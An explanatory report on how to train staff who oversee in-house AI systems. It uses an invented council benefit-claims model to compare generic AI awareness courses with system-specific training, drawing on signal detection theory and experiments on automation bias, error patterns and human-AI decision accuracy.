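# Training operators to oversee in-house AI systems: system-specific content and generic awareness courses

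## What does an operator of an in-house AI system oversee?

An in-house AI system is one that an organisation builds, or pays a contractor to build, for its own use. A hospital might train one on its own scans, or a bank on its own loan records. Because the system is not a commercial product, it comes with no vendor manual or training course. Its operators are the people who work with its outputs and whom the organisation expects to notice and correct its errors. They provide human oversight, which means monitoring the system in use and intervening to reduce the harm its errors do.

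Organisations can prepare operators for this in two broad ways. A generic awareness course teaches what AI is, what typically goes wrong with it and how to use it responsibly, and its content is the same whatever system the learner operates. System-specific training covers one system's known failures, the cues that reveal them, the decisions its outputs inform and the action open to the operator. Few studies have compared the two directly, so much of the evidence for either is indirect.

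The content of the training matters because having a human involved guarantees little. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. In a paper on automated decisions, EDPS (2025) warned that adding a person to the process is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes, often because the organisation has set up the oversight badly or lacks control over the system. In a later checklist, EDPS (2026) advised organisations to tailor oversight to each system's context and support it with training.

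### An invented example: the benefit-claims model

Suppose a city council pays housing benefit, a contribution towards the rent of tenants on low incomes, and its data team has built a model to pick out claims for extra checks. The team trained the model on several years of past claims for which investigators had established whether the claimant's details were correct. For a new claim, the model uses the entries on the form (income and its source, the members of the household, the rent, the date the tenancy began) and the council's records of the claimant's earlier claims, including late documents and past overpayments. It does not use scanned letters, payslips or notes of phone calls, all of which the caseworker can open.

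The system either marks a claim or leaves it unmarked. A mark means that the claim resembles past claims that contained wrong details, not that fraud has been found. A caseworker then confirms or overrides the mark. If she confirms it, an investigation team asks the tenant for bank statements and a letter from the landlord, and the council pays nothing until the team has finished. If she overrides it, payment goes ahead. Payment also goes ahead for an unmarked claim, unless the caseworker decides to send it for checks.

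If the caseworker confirms a wrong mark, the tenant goes weeks without rent money and may fall into arrears or lose the tenancy. The council wastes its investigators' time and probably has a complaint to answer. If the model fails to mark a claim with wrong details and the caseworker also passes it, the council overpays. The tenant may suffer later, because the council will want its money back even if the wrong detail was an honest mistake. This second kind of error is also harder to find, because a wrong mark is exposed when investigators find nothing, but nobody looks again at a claim that went straight to payment.

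Suppose also that the model does badly with agency workers because their pay varies from week to week, which makes their income entries fluctuate much as false entries did in the old claims. A caseworker who has just taken a generic awareness course knows that AI models make mistakes and may treat some groups unfairly. System-specific training would tell her about the problem with agency workers and direct her to the payslips that the model does not take as input. It would also teach her that confirming a mark stops the rent money, and show her how to override a mark.

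### Where the operator stands

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more fully, as a deliberate activity aimed at sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It measures the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By this measure, a caseworker who reads every claim but catches none of the model's errors is not overseeing the system effectively. In practice, "deliberate" also means that the organisation must designate particular people, train them and give them a place in its structure.

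Those people may do different jobs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. In systemic oversight, developers or designers watch how the system behaves over many cases and retrain or redesign it. In compliance oversight, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. The operator works in real time. She can correct the claim in front of her and report a suspicion to the data team, but she cannot repair the model.

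Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a finer distinction based on what happens if the person does nothing. Her role is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and corrective if the decision takes effect by default but she can stop or change it. The council's caseworker has both roles, because a marked claim goes nowhere until she has dealt with the mark, while an unmarked one goes to payment unless she steps in. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for the corrective role, and only for people whom someone has "systematically prepared" to monitor and intervene. By that definition, someone who clicks "confirm" all day is a necessary part of the process but oversees nothing. For training, the broader usage seems more practical, since the caseworker averts harm by overriding a wrong mark in either role.

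The double role creates a difficulty that no course removes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the system that ranks them. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, the two duties conflict. A caseworker with a daily quota of claims faces a similar conflict, because checking the model's work slows down her own. Baum and Laux suggest putting an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer when the front-line person cannot avoid holding both roles.

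### How operators go wrong

The vocabulary for describing reliance on automated aids comes from research that long predates current AI, much of it in aviation and medicine. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence warrants, as when the caseworker treats a mark as proof that something is wrong with the claim instead of examining the case. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

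Two kinds of error follow from it:

- A commission error is following a wrong recommendation: the caseworker confirms a mark on an agency worker's claim although the payslips in the file explain the odd income.
- An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it: she passes an unmarked claim although the rent on the form differs from the rent in the tenancy agreement.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of mistakes in prescriptions. Participants acted on false alerts. When the software failed to raise an alert, they also missed more prescribing errors than participants without the software, evidently because the lack of an alert discouraged them from looking.

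Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, for example when the caseworker stops opening the supporting documents after a quiet month. Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of the experimental literature, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. They regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn to other work when a system performs well, but that problems begin when a long run without bad consequences makes people careless.

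The opposite mistake gets less attention but matters just as much for course design. People who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override correct outputs. A caseworker who overrides every mark will never make a commission error, but she makes the model useless. A rise in overrides after a course is therefore weak evidence that the course worked. Operators need to tell right outputs from wrong ones so that they override only the wrong ones.

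### What effective oversight requires

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They hold that a person is effective if and only if she meets four conditions, all to a degree that suits the context.

Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the decision situation. The person needs to understand what the system is doing, which risks are present, how she can influence the system and what will happen if she does. Her knowledge may have gaps as long as she knows enough to do the job.

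Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or reports from the overseer that nobody in the workplace acts on. At the council, an override would be a pseudo-option if a supervisor routinely reversed it.

Self-control means that the person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Lack of sleep or tedium can undermine it. One example is a job watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

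Finally, an overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. An overseer may lack motivation or have a competing interest. They may also use the role to do harm, as a racist would by overriding a university admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

Training could in principle serve all four, as Sterz and colleagues note: people can learn to recognise that their attention is slipping, or what the role demands of them. In practice it helps most with knowledge. The council gives its caseworker causal power by building an override and respecting her use of it. Her self-control depends heavily on workload and job design, and her intentions on what managers reward. A course can explain the override button but cannot supply one, and an afternoon of training on vigilance does little to counter the pressure of a quota. But she will know that the model does badly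 with agency workers only if someone tells or shows her. A better screen could provide some of this knowledge, for instance by displaying how uncertain the model's output is. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring in a similar way. The relevant cues must be available, which depends largely on how the system captures and displays information, and operators must then detect the cues and interpret them correctly. In this account, training supports detection and interpretation.

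Training supports oversight but is not itself a form of it. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, classes training, system design and organisational conditions as necessary enablers of oversight.

A serious objection to expecting much from training is Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Their 2010 review covers older kinds of decision aid, but there is no obvious reason to think the psychology it describes has changed. Sterz and colleagues, however, cite evidence that people who encounter a system's errors during training can become better at identifying those errors later, on the real system. The two findings are compatible if training teaches people where to look for errors without changing their general tendency to rely on the machine. A caseworker might still trust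 marks too readily but open the payslips whenever the claimant works for an agency. If so, a course that only warns people about automation bias targets the tendency that is hardest to change.

### What is peculiar to in-house systems

Most writing on oversight assumes that one organisation supplies the system and another uses it. EU law, for example, distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. According to Langer and colleagues, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained at the seminar that the provider of a high-risk system determines the oversight measures, and the deployer carries out some of them by following the provider's instructions for use. A council that builds its own model fills both roles. Any instructions pass from its data team to its benefits office, so there is no outside customer to complain if they are missing.

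An in-house system also has no outside users to discover its faults. At the same seminar, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University described how members of the public investigate and document the failures of widely used platforms, and find harms that formal audits miss. When a product has thousands of users in different organisations, they can build a shared record of its faults this way. The council's model has a few dozen users in one office, who learn the same habits from one another. Its errors affect tenants, but they see only a delayed payment and may not know that a model was involved.

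The system also changes. Gaube and colleagues list model drift (a change in how well a model performs over time) and ever shorter cycles from development to use among the problems for overseers of any AI system. Commercial products also change, sometimes without notice, but an in-house team can retrain its model on newer claims or shift the threshold for a mark without publishing release notes or asking anyone outside the team. What the caseworker learned in spring about agency workers may be out of date by autumn, and the system may have a new weakness.

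Information about these failures usually exists where operators do not look. The developers know some of it, but more is in the validation files, which record how the model performed on test cases with known answers. The template that Gaube and colleagues propose for documenting oversight has an entry for a system's "known limitations or failure modes", and at the council only the data team could fill it in from the start. The caseworker handles claims one at a time, so she cannot tell from any single claim that the model makes errors with agency workers as a group. An analyst could find that pattern in the validation files within an afternoon, if the files record who works for an agency and someone thinks to ask.

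An advantage of building in-house is that the council already has the material for system-specific training, although it is divided between two departments. The council owns its files and employs, or at least once hired, the people who made them, so it can break the errors down by any group of claimants it has recorded. A vendor's customer may see only a summary figure, or no test results at all. The council's caseworkers also know things that the data team does not, such as what an agency payslip looks like in a slow month.

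## Why does catching errors depend on knowing the system?

When a caseworker reviews the model's output on a claim, she has to judge whether it is right, usually on incomplete evidence. Psychologists analyse such judgements with signal detection theory, which they also apply to whether a listener heard a faint tone or a witness has seen a face before. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, extend the theory to AI oversight. They argue that effective oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors, and that the theory helps explain when they will.

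When signal detection theory is applied to oversight, the signal is a wrong output. Sensitivity is how well the operator tells wrong outputs from right ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of an error she needs before she calls an output wrong. Lowering the criterion makes her more likely to override outputs, but it doesn't improve her ability to tell which ones are wrong.

Both come from two proportions: the hit rate H, which is the share of wrong outputs that she overrides, and the false alarm rate F, which is the share of right outputs that she overrides. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas for sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

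d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If an operator overrides right and wrong outputs at the same rate, her sensitivity is zero, however many errors she catches.

### What a general warning can change

Suppose the council's model processes 1,000 claims and gets 80 wrong, either by marking claims it should not have marked or by missing claims it should have marked. The caseworker catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 10% of the 920 correct outputs, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.03. She then takes a course that warns her that AI models are often mistaken. The course makes her warier but does not teach her which outputs to doubt, so her sensitivity stays the same. If she now catches 60% of the errors, then by the formula she also overrides about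 22% of the correct outputs.

| Operator | Errors she catches (of 80) | Right outputs she overrides (of 920) | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 32 | 92 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Warier, no better informed | 48 | about 202 | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| Better informed | 48 | 92 | 1.53 | 0.51 |

After the warning, she catches 16 more errors but also wrongly overrides about 110 more correct outputs, so only about one in eight of her extra overrides is justified. To catch the same 48 errors without the extra false alarms, she would need higher sensitivity, as in the bottom row.

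The example also shows how little an operator may add. The model alone gets 920 claims right, but the total falls to 860 with the caseworker's overrides and to about 766 after the warning. This does not mean that the council should remove her, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. But a count of the errors she catches would not show the fall in correct claims, and would make the warier operator look as good as the better informed one. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* makes the same criticism of misinformation research, where a test that measures only how well people spot false items cannot show whether they have also started to reject true ones.

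Benk and Miller found in an experiment that the criterion can change without a change in sensitivity. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked without AI, while others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations led people to accept a theme on less evidence, but neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. Because participants were detecting themes rather than AI errors, and word puzzles are very different from benefit claims, the result is more relevant to the theory than to any kind of training.

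It is less certain whether real warnings move only the criterion. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people handle plausible but false answers from chatbots, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. Some warnings may not change how readily people follow the advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed labels changed what people thought of a chatbot that flattered them, but no label reliably made them less susceptible to its advice.

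Two experiments are more favourable to warnings. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people answers from an early version of ChatGPT, some of which the researchers had made false. A one-line warning lowered people's ratings of the false answers without significantly lowering their ratings of the genuine ones. That looks like better sensitivity, but the effect was small and some of the falsehoods were blatant (one answer changed a colour from white to neon green). The study also compared average ratings on a five-point scale, and according to *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, such averages can suggest better discernment when only people's criteria have changed.

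*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) used a stricter measure. Its 400 participants answered each question alone, saw advice from a chatbot, and then answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a standard reminder to verify it. On logic questions from a law school admission test, this group was better than the control group at following right advice and ignoring wrong advice. When participants estimated the number of beans in a jar from photographs, the reminder did not help them tell good advice from bad.

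This may be because a logic question contains everything needed to check the answer, while many of the beans are hidden. A warning that gets people to look again could then raise sensitivity wherever a second look is enough to check the answer. The caseworker might benefit too if she had time to open every supporting document on every claim. But with a daily quota she can check only some claims this closely, and the warning doesn't help her decide which.

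### Measuring whether a failure pattern is worth knowing

A failure pattern is a describable type of case on which a system is wrong unusually often. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding which patterns are worth teaching. They work with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but the measures suit any system that has a set of test cases with known answers. Let D_w be the cases on which the system is wrong, D_c the cases on which it is right, and G the cases that fit the pattern. Vertical bars mean "the number of":

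coverage(G) = |G ∩ D_w| / |D_w|

error ratio(G) = |G ∩ D_w| / |G ∩ D_c|

Coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of right ones, among cases that fit the pattern. An error ratio of 0.5 means the system is wrong in one of every three such cases.

A pattern needs a reasonable score on both coverage and error ratio. If coverage is low, the operator will seldom meet an error of that kind. If coverage is very high, the pattern may be too broad to act on. Stringham and colleagues give the example of "complex problem solving", which could include many errors but also many cases that the system gets right. They set their threshold at an error ratio of 0.5 but do not recommend it for every use. They suggest that in medical diagnosis, even a pattern on which the system is wrong one time in four may deserve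 a warning.

Suppose an analyst at the council checks the validation files and finds that the model's errors with fluctuating pay extend beyond agency workers. Self-employed people with irregular income account for 100 of the 1,000 claims and 40 of the 80 errors. The coverage of this pattern is 40/80, or 0.5. Its error ratio is 40/60, or about 0.67, compared with 80/920, or about 0.09, for all claims.

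Suppose the caseworker has time for 100 full checks, and that a full check always reveals whether the output was right. If she picks claims at random, she can expect to find about 8 errors. If she checks the self-employed group, she finds 40. The gain comes entirely from knowing which group to check, since her time and her general suspicion of the model are the same in both cases.

The pattern is also a better guide than her own judgement was. If she overrode every output in the group and no others, she would catch half of the errors and wrongly override 60 correct outputs, about 6.5% of all the correct ones. By the formula above, that corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.5, compared with her earlier 1.03. Overriding the whole group would still be a bad way to treat it, because she would be wrong about 60 of every 100 people. A tenant's membership of the group is a reason to open their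 invoices and bank statements and decide from those whether to override.

If the form records self-employment and monthly income, the council could program the software to send every such claim for a full check. That would probably be better than teaching operators to spot these claims, and repairing the model would be better still. But whoever carries out the full check still needs to know what the model tends to get wrong to do it well. Some patterns are also visible only in documents that the model does not take as input, so the software could not pick out those claims.

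### What the output decides

How much evidence an operator should need before overriding the model depends on the consequences of that decision, as well as on where the model fails. The textbook page *theory of signal detection* describes how researchers shift people's criteria for reporting a signal by changing the rewards. Someone who earns $10 for each signal detected and loses $1 for each false alarm becomes readier to report a signal, while someone who earns $1 and loses $10 becomes more cautious. Operators face payoffs too, although their mistakes mostly harm other people.

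A neighbouring council might use the same model only to order a queue, so that marked claims go to the most experienced caseworker while payment continues. A wrong mark would then take up half an hour of somebody's time instead of stopping a tenant's rent money for weeks. The warier caseworker in the table caught 16 more errors but also made about 110 more wrong overrides, so the extra wariness is worthwhile only if missing an error does at least about seven times as much harm as overriding a right output. That is conceivable where a mark stops a payment, but hard to believe where it only orders a queue.

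It also matters which way the operator errs. Overriding a correct mark may lead to an overpayment, while wrongly sending an unmarked claim for checks leaves an honest tenant without rent money. Assuming that losing the rent is the greater harm, the operator should need less evidence to override a mark than to send an unmarked claim for checks. General suspicion of AI would make the operator more willing to do both.

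How suspicious an operator should be also depends on how the system's accuracy compares with hers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection theory to analyse over 41,000 human decisions from 10 datasets, in tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. In its model, a person about as accurate as the AI does best with no bias for or against its advice. She should accept more of the advice if the AI is more accurate than she is, and less if it is less accurate.

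The people in the datasets mostly held too firmly to their own judgement. When their first judgement conflicted with the AI's, they adopted right advice in only 34% of cases, though they rejected wrong advice in 80%. These averages correspond to a sensitivity of only about 0.4. Berger and colleagues conclude that people discriminated poorly between good and bad advice and also relied on advice too little. A general warning about automation bias would probably have made them rely on it even less. Automation bias is a real danger, but an operator cannot know whether she should trust the system more or less until somebody tells her how accurate it is on cases like hers.

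A model may also predict something other than what its operator has to decide. The council's model predicts whether a claim contains wrong details, whereas the caseworker decides whether to stop a tenant's money. A tenant who enters the wrong start date for the tenancy may still be entitled to the same amount. The model would be correct to mark that claim, but the mark would be a poor reason to withhold the rent. The validation files record such a mark as a success, so the error count of 80 would rise if the council also counted marks that should not have held up a payment.

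Someone has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can train people to detect one. In their signal detection account, Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, and point out that detecting unfairness requires choosing a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of software that selects candidates for job interviews. If the vendor has adopted its own minimum selection rates for minority groups, it is unclear whether the person overseeing the software at another company must accept those rates as the test of fairness. An in-house system has no vendor to set the standard, so unless the benefits office chooses one, the data team will already have done so through the labels in the training data.

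### Where the argument weakens

All this depends on errors clustering in a way that somebody can describe. Stringham and colleagues note that if errors are scattered across many small types, there will be too many types to remember and each will be too narrow to be much use. They looked for clusters in a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill that each problem tests. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, five groups had an error ratio of at least 0.5, and together they contained 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one group had a ratio that high, and it contained 11.2% of the model's errors.

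Both models are now out of date, and a comparison of two models cannot establish a trend. Still, it seems plausible that an organisation which keeps fixing its system's most obvious weaknesses will be left with errors that are harder to describe. The lack of a cluster may also mean only that the available labels do not match the way the system fails. A council that does not record how income varies from month to month would never find the self-employed group, however badly the model handled its claims. If there is no pattern to teach, the operator can still use some system-specific knowledge, such as the overall error rate and the consequences of an override, but this will not help her choose which claims to open.

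Knowing an error pattern also helps an operator little without independent evidence of the truth. Suppose the caseworker could see only the form entries that the model used. She would know that the model is wrong on 40 of the 100 self-employed claims, but not which 40. Overriding them all would correct 40 outputs but make 60 correct ones wrong, while overriding none would leave all 40 errors. She could do better only by passing the claims to someone with access to the documents. Stringham and colleagues leave open the similar problem of what to do with people who recognise that they should not use the AI on a task but cannot complete it themselves.

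One of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed comes close to this situation. Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. On their own they were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Because they had so little basis for judging the reviews themselves, they would have done better to accept more of the AI's advice.

Adding an independent reviewer does not necessarily solve the problem. Berger and colleagues also simulated a process in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's output settles any disagreement. Overall accuracy was 4.45 percentage points higher than when people received the AI's advice directly. But when the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person sided against the AI in only 47% of those cases. People working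 without the AI evidently tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI does. The caseworker needs different evidence, such as an invoice, and not merely a separate opinion based on the same form.

People who lack such evidence do not reliably withhold judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that participants with access to wrong AI advice became less willing to suspend judgement. In one experiment, their confidence rose while the proportion of questions they answered correctly fell by about 18 percentage points. An organisation also cannot count on operators to work out a system's weaknesses for themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received no feedback often resisted an assistant's false claims, yet afterwards they trusted it as much as other participants trusted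 a helpful assistant. The paper suggests that they were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Caseworkers also get hardly any feedback on unmarked claims.

Even a well-chosen pattern doesn't cover every error. In the example, 40 of the 80 errors are among the other 900 claims, and a caseworker who has learned to watch for irregular income may stop watching for anything else. If she spends her 100 full checks on the self-employed group and accepts the rest without review, she catches 40 errors, up from the 32 she caught by judgement alone before she knew the pattern. If she also keeps catching 40% of the errors among the other claims, the total rises to 56.

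Narrowing attention this way would do harm if the pattern covered fewer errors. Had the group contained only 24 of the 80 errors, a caseworker who ignored everything else would have caught 24 instead of 32. An operator who stops looking outside the pattern catches more errors than before only if the pattern covers a larger share of errors than she used to catch. A pattern that covers 11.2% of errors, like the one for GPT-4o, would rarely be enough. Operators may also see the pattern where it does not apply, as some participants apparently did when Stringham and colleagues taught people a model's weaknesses.

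Coverage is also only a share of the errors that the organisation knows about. If the council's test cases, like its training data, come only from investigated claims, the calculation will leave out any kind of claim that has never been investigated. If the caseworker moved 10 of her 100 full checks from the self-employed group to random claims outside it, she would expect to miss four errors in the group and find less than one elsewhere. But only those 10 checks could reveal a weakness that nobody had yet described.

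## How well do people oversee an AI system whose weaknesses they have not been taught?

Several hundred experiments have compared people who work with an AI system to people who work alone. For the broadest summary, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find studies of generative AI and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people did better with AI than without it, by about half a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also measured the AI on its own. In those, people with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

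The second comparison matters more for oversight, because a council that has a caseworker oversee a model expects the pair to make fewer mistakes than the model alone. A person can do much better with AI than without it and still make the AI's results worse. Results vary widely around the average, though, and some come from tasks such as writing, in which nobody is overseeing anything. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. The summary includes only peer-reviewed work, so it probably lags behind the newest models.

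The shortfall predates generative AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and again found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). In nearly all of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

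One research team tested people on two tasks, using the same screen and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

If that is right, knowledge of the task can partly substitute for knowledge of the system. A caseworker who understands housing benefit better than the model does may catch its errors without being told where they are most common. Caseworkers whom the model outperforms have much less to rely on, and their number grows with every improvement to the model.

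### When the advice is wrong

People's average performance across right and wrong outputs doesn't show how well they do when the system is wrong, which is when an overseer is needed. Some of the clearest measurements of this come from radiology, where researchers can pair a wrong suggestion with an image whose correct answer is known.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists sorted breast images into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and chose what should happen to the patient next. Wrong estimates from the AI did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the categories, but they led to significantly worse choices about the patient. Even when trainees had the category right, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of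 cases. The council's caseworker could make the same mistake if she read the payslips correctly but left the payment stopped because the model had marked the claim. A test of whether she could tell that the income was genuine would not detect this mistake.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, found very large effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category. They believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product credible. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

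| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Implied score on the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 24.7 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 25.7 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28.5 |

The last column applies the two percentages to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 28. By this rough calculation, only the very experienced radiologists did at least that well, and only barely. Most of the errors followed wrong suggestions, but all three groups also misread nearly a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was right.

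The first ten suggestions were correct, so the radiologists had reason to think the product was more reliable than it was. A caseworker who starts in a month when few claimants are agency workers could likewise overestimate the reliability of the council's model.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also found that experience helps. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI findings, some of which wrongly flagged harmless anatomy as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Without the AI, inexperienced readers rated the wrongly flagged scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in only 7. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each figure comes from only a handful of people, but both experiments suggest that skill in reading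 the images offers some protection, though not nearly enough in Dratsch's.

### When the advice discriminates

Overseeing a system for unfairness is harder to study, because a single recommendation seldom looks unfair. The largest experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to pay back, and used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. In 2023 they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of the original participants.

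About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third had a "generic" model that used gender and nationality among its inputs, and the rest had a "fair" model that did not. The generic models were right about 91% of the time and the fair ones about 85%. Both figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test data. The generic models strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

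The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who chose without AI tended to prefer women, those with the fair model showed no such preference, and those with the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals did not follow either model closely, but even this weak influence was apparently enough to change who got the job or the loan. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their participants as averse to algorithms rather than biased towards automation.

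This result suggests that knowing a system's weaknesses may not solve the problem, because these participants knew about the weakness. The instructions told them that the generic model took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how much each characteristic counted.

Two features of the experiment may explain why this made so little difference. The professionals earned more when the applicants they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by following either model than they did from their own choices, so correcting the discrimination could cost them money. The instructions also named the flaw but didn't explain what to do about it. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants asked for more guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions were right. They also put their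 company's interests before their own view of fairness. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these overseers may have lacked fitting intentions more than epistemic access.

People seem to have followed biased advice more readily in US hiring decisions. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington study in which 528 participants were given simulated AI recommendations while screening applicants for 16 kinds of job. Their decisions mirrored the racial bias in the recommendations, even when that bias was moderate.

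Overseers can also add their own bias. In an experiment reported in *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), participants used an algorithm's risk scores to predict the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. When the defendant was black, they were 36.4% more likely to raise the algorithm's score and 21.5% less likely to lower it. An organisation that counts overrides as evidence of working oversight would have counted these biased overrides too.

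### Do people find the weaknesses out for themselves?

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether people learn how an AI system fails by working with it, and it gave them ideal conditions for learning. Its two experiments involved a total of 223 physicians, recruited through an online survey platform. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient had recovered.

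The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| Drug and AI label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
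|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "lowly sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "lowly sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the label when treating and again when judging the drug. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same with members of the public, so medical training does not seem to have helped.

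Part of the reason may be that following a wrong label produces evidence that seems to support it. Based on the averages in the table, a physician in the first experiment treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. She would then have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. The gap arose because she treated more of the first group, but it seemed to show that the AI had sorted the patients correctly. To notice the error, she had to compare only the patients she had treated, about 70% of whom recovered in each group.

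In the second experiment, treatment made no difference to recovery, so about 21 patients recovered in each group. But physicians treated more patients in the "highly sensitive" group, so about twice as many patients in that group were treated and then recovered. Vinas and colleagues point to the same mechanism, in which people tend to believe that a treatment causes recovery when they give it often and patients often recover.

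A similar illusion would make the council's model look better than it is. Investigators examine the claims that caseworkers send them, most of which the model has marked, and every false detail they find seems to confirm that the marks are good. Unmarked claims are hardly ever rechecked, so a caseworker could work with the model for years and see little except its successes.

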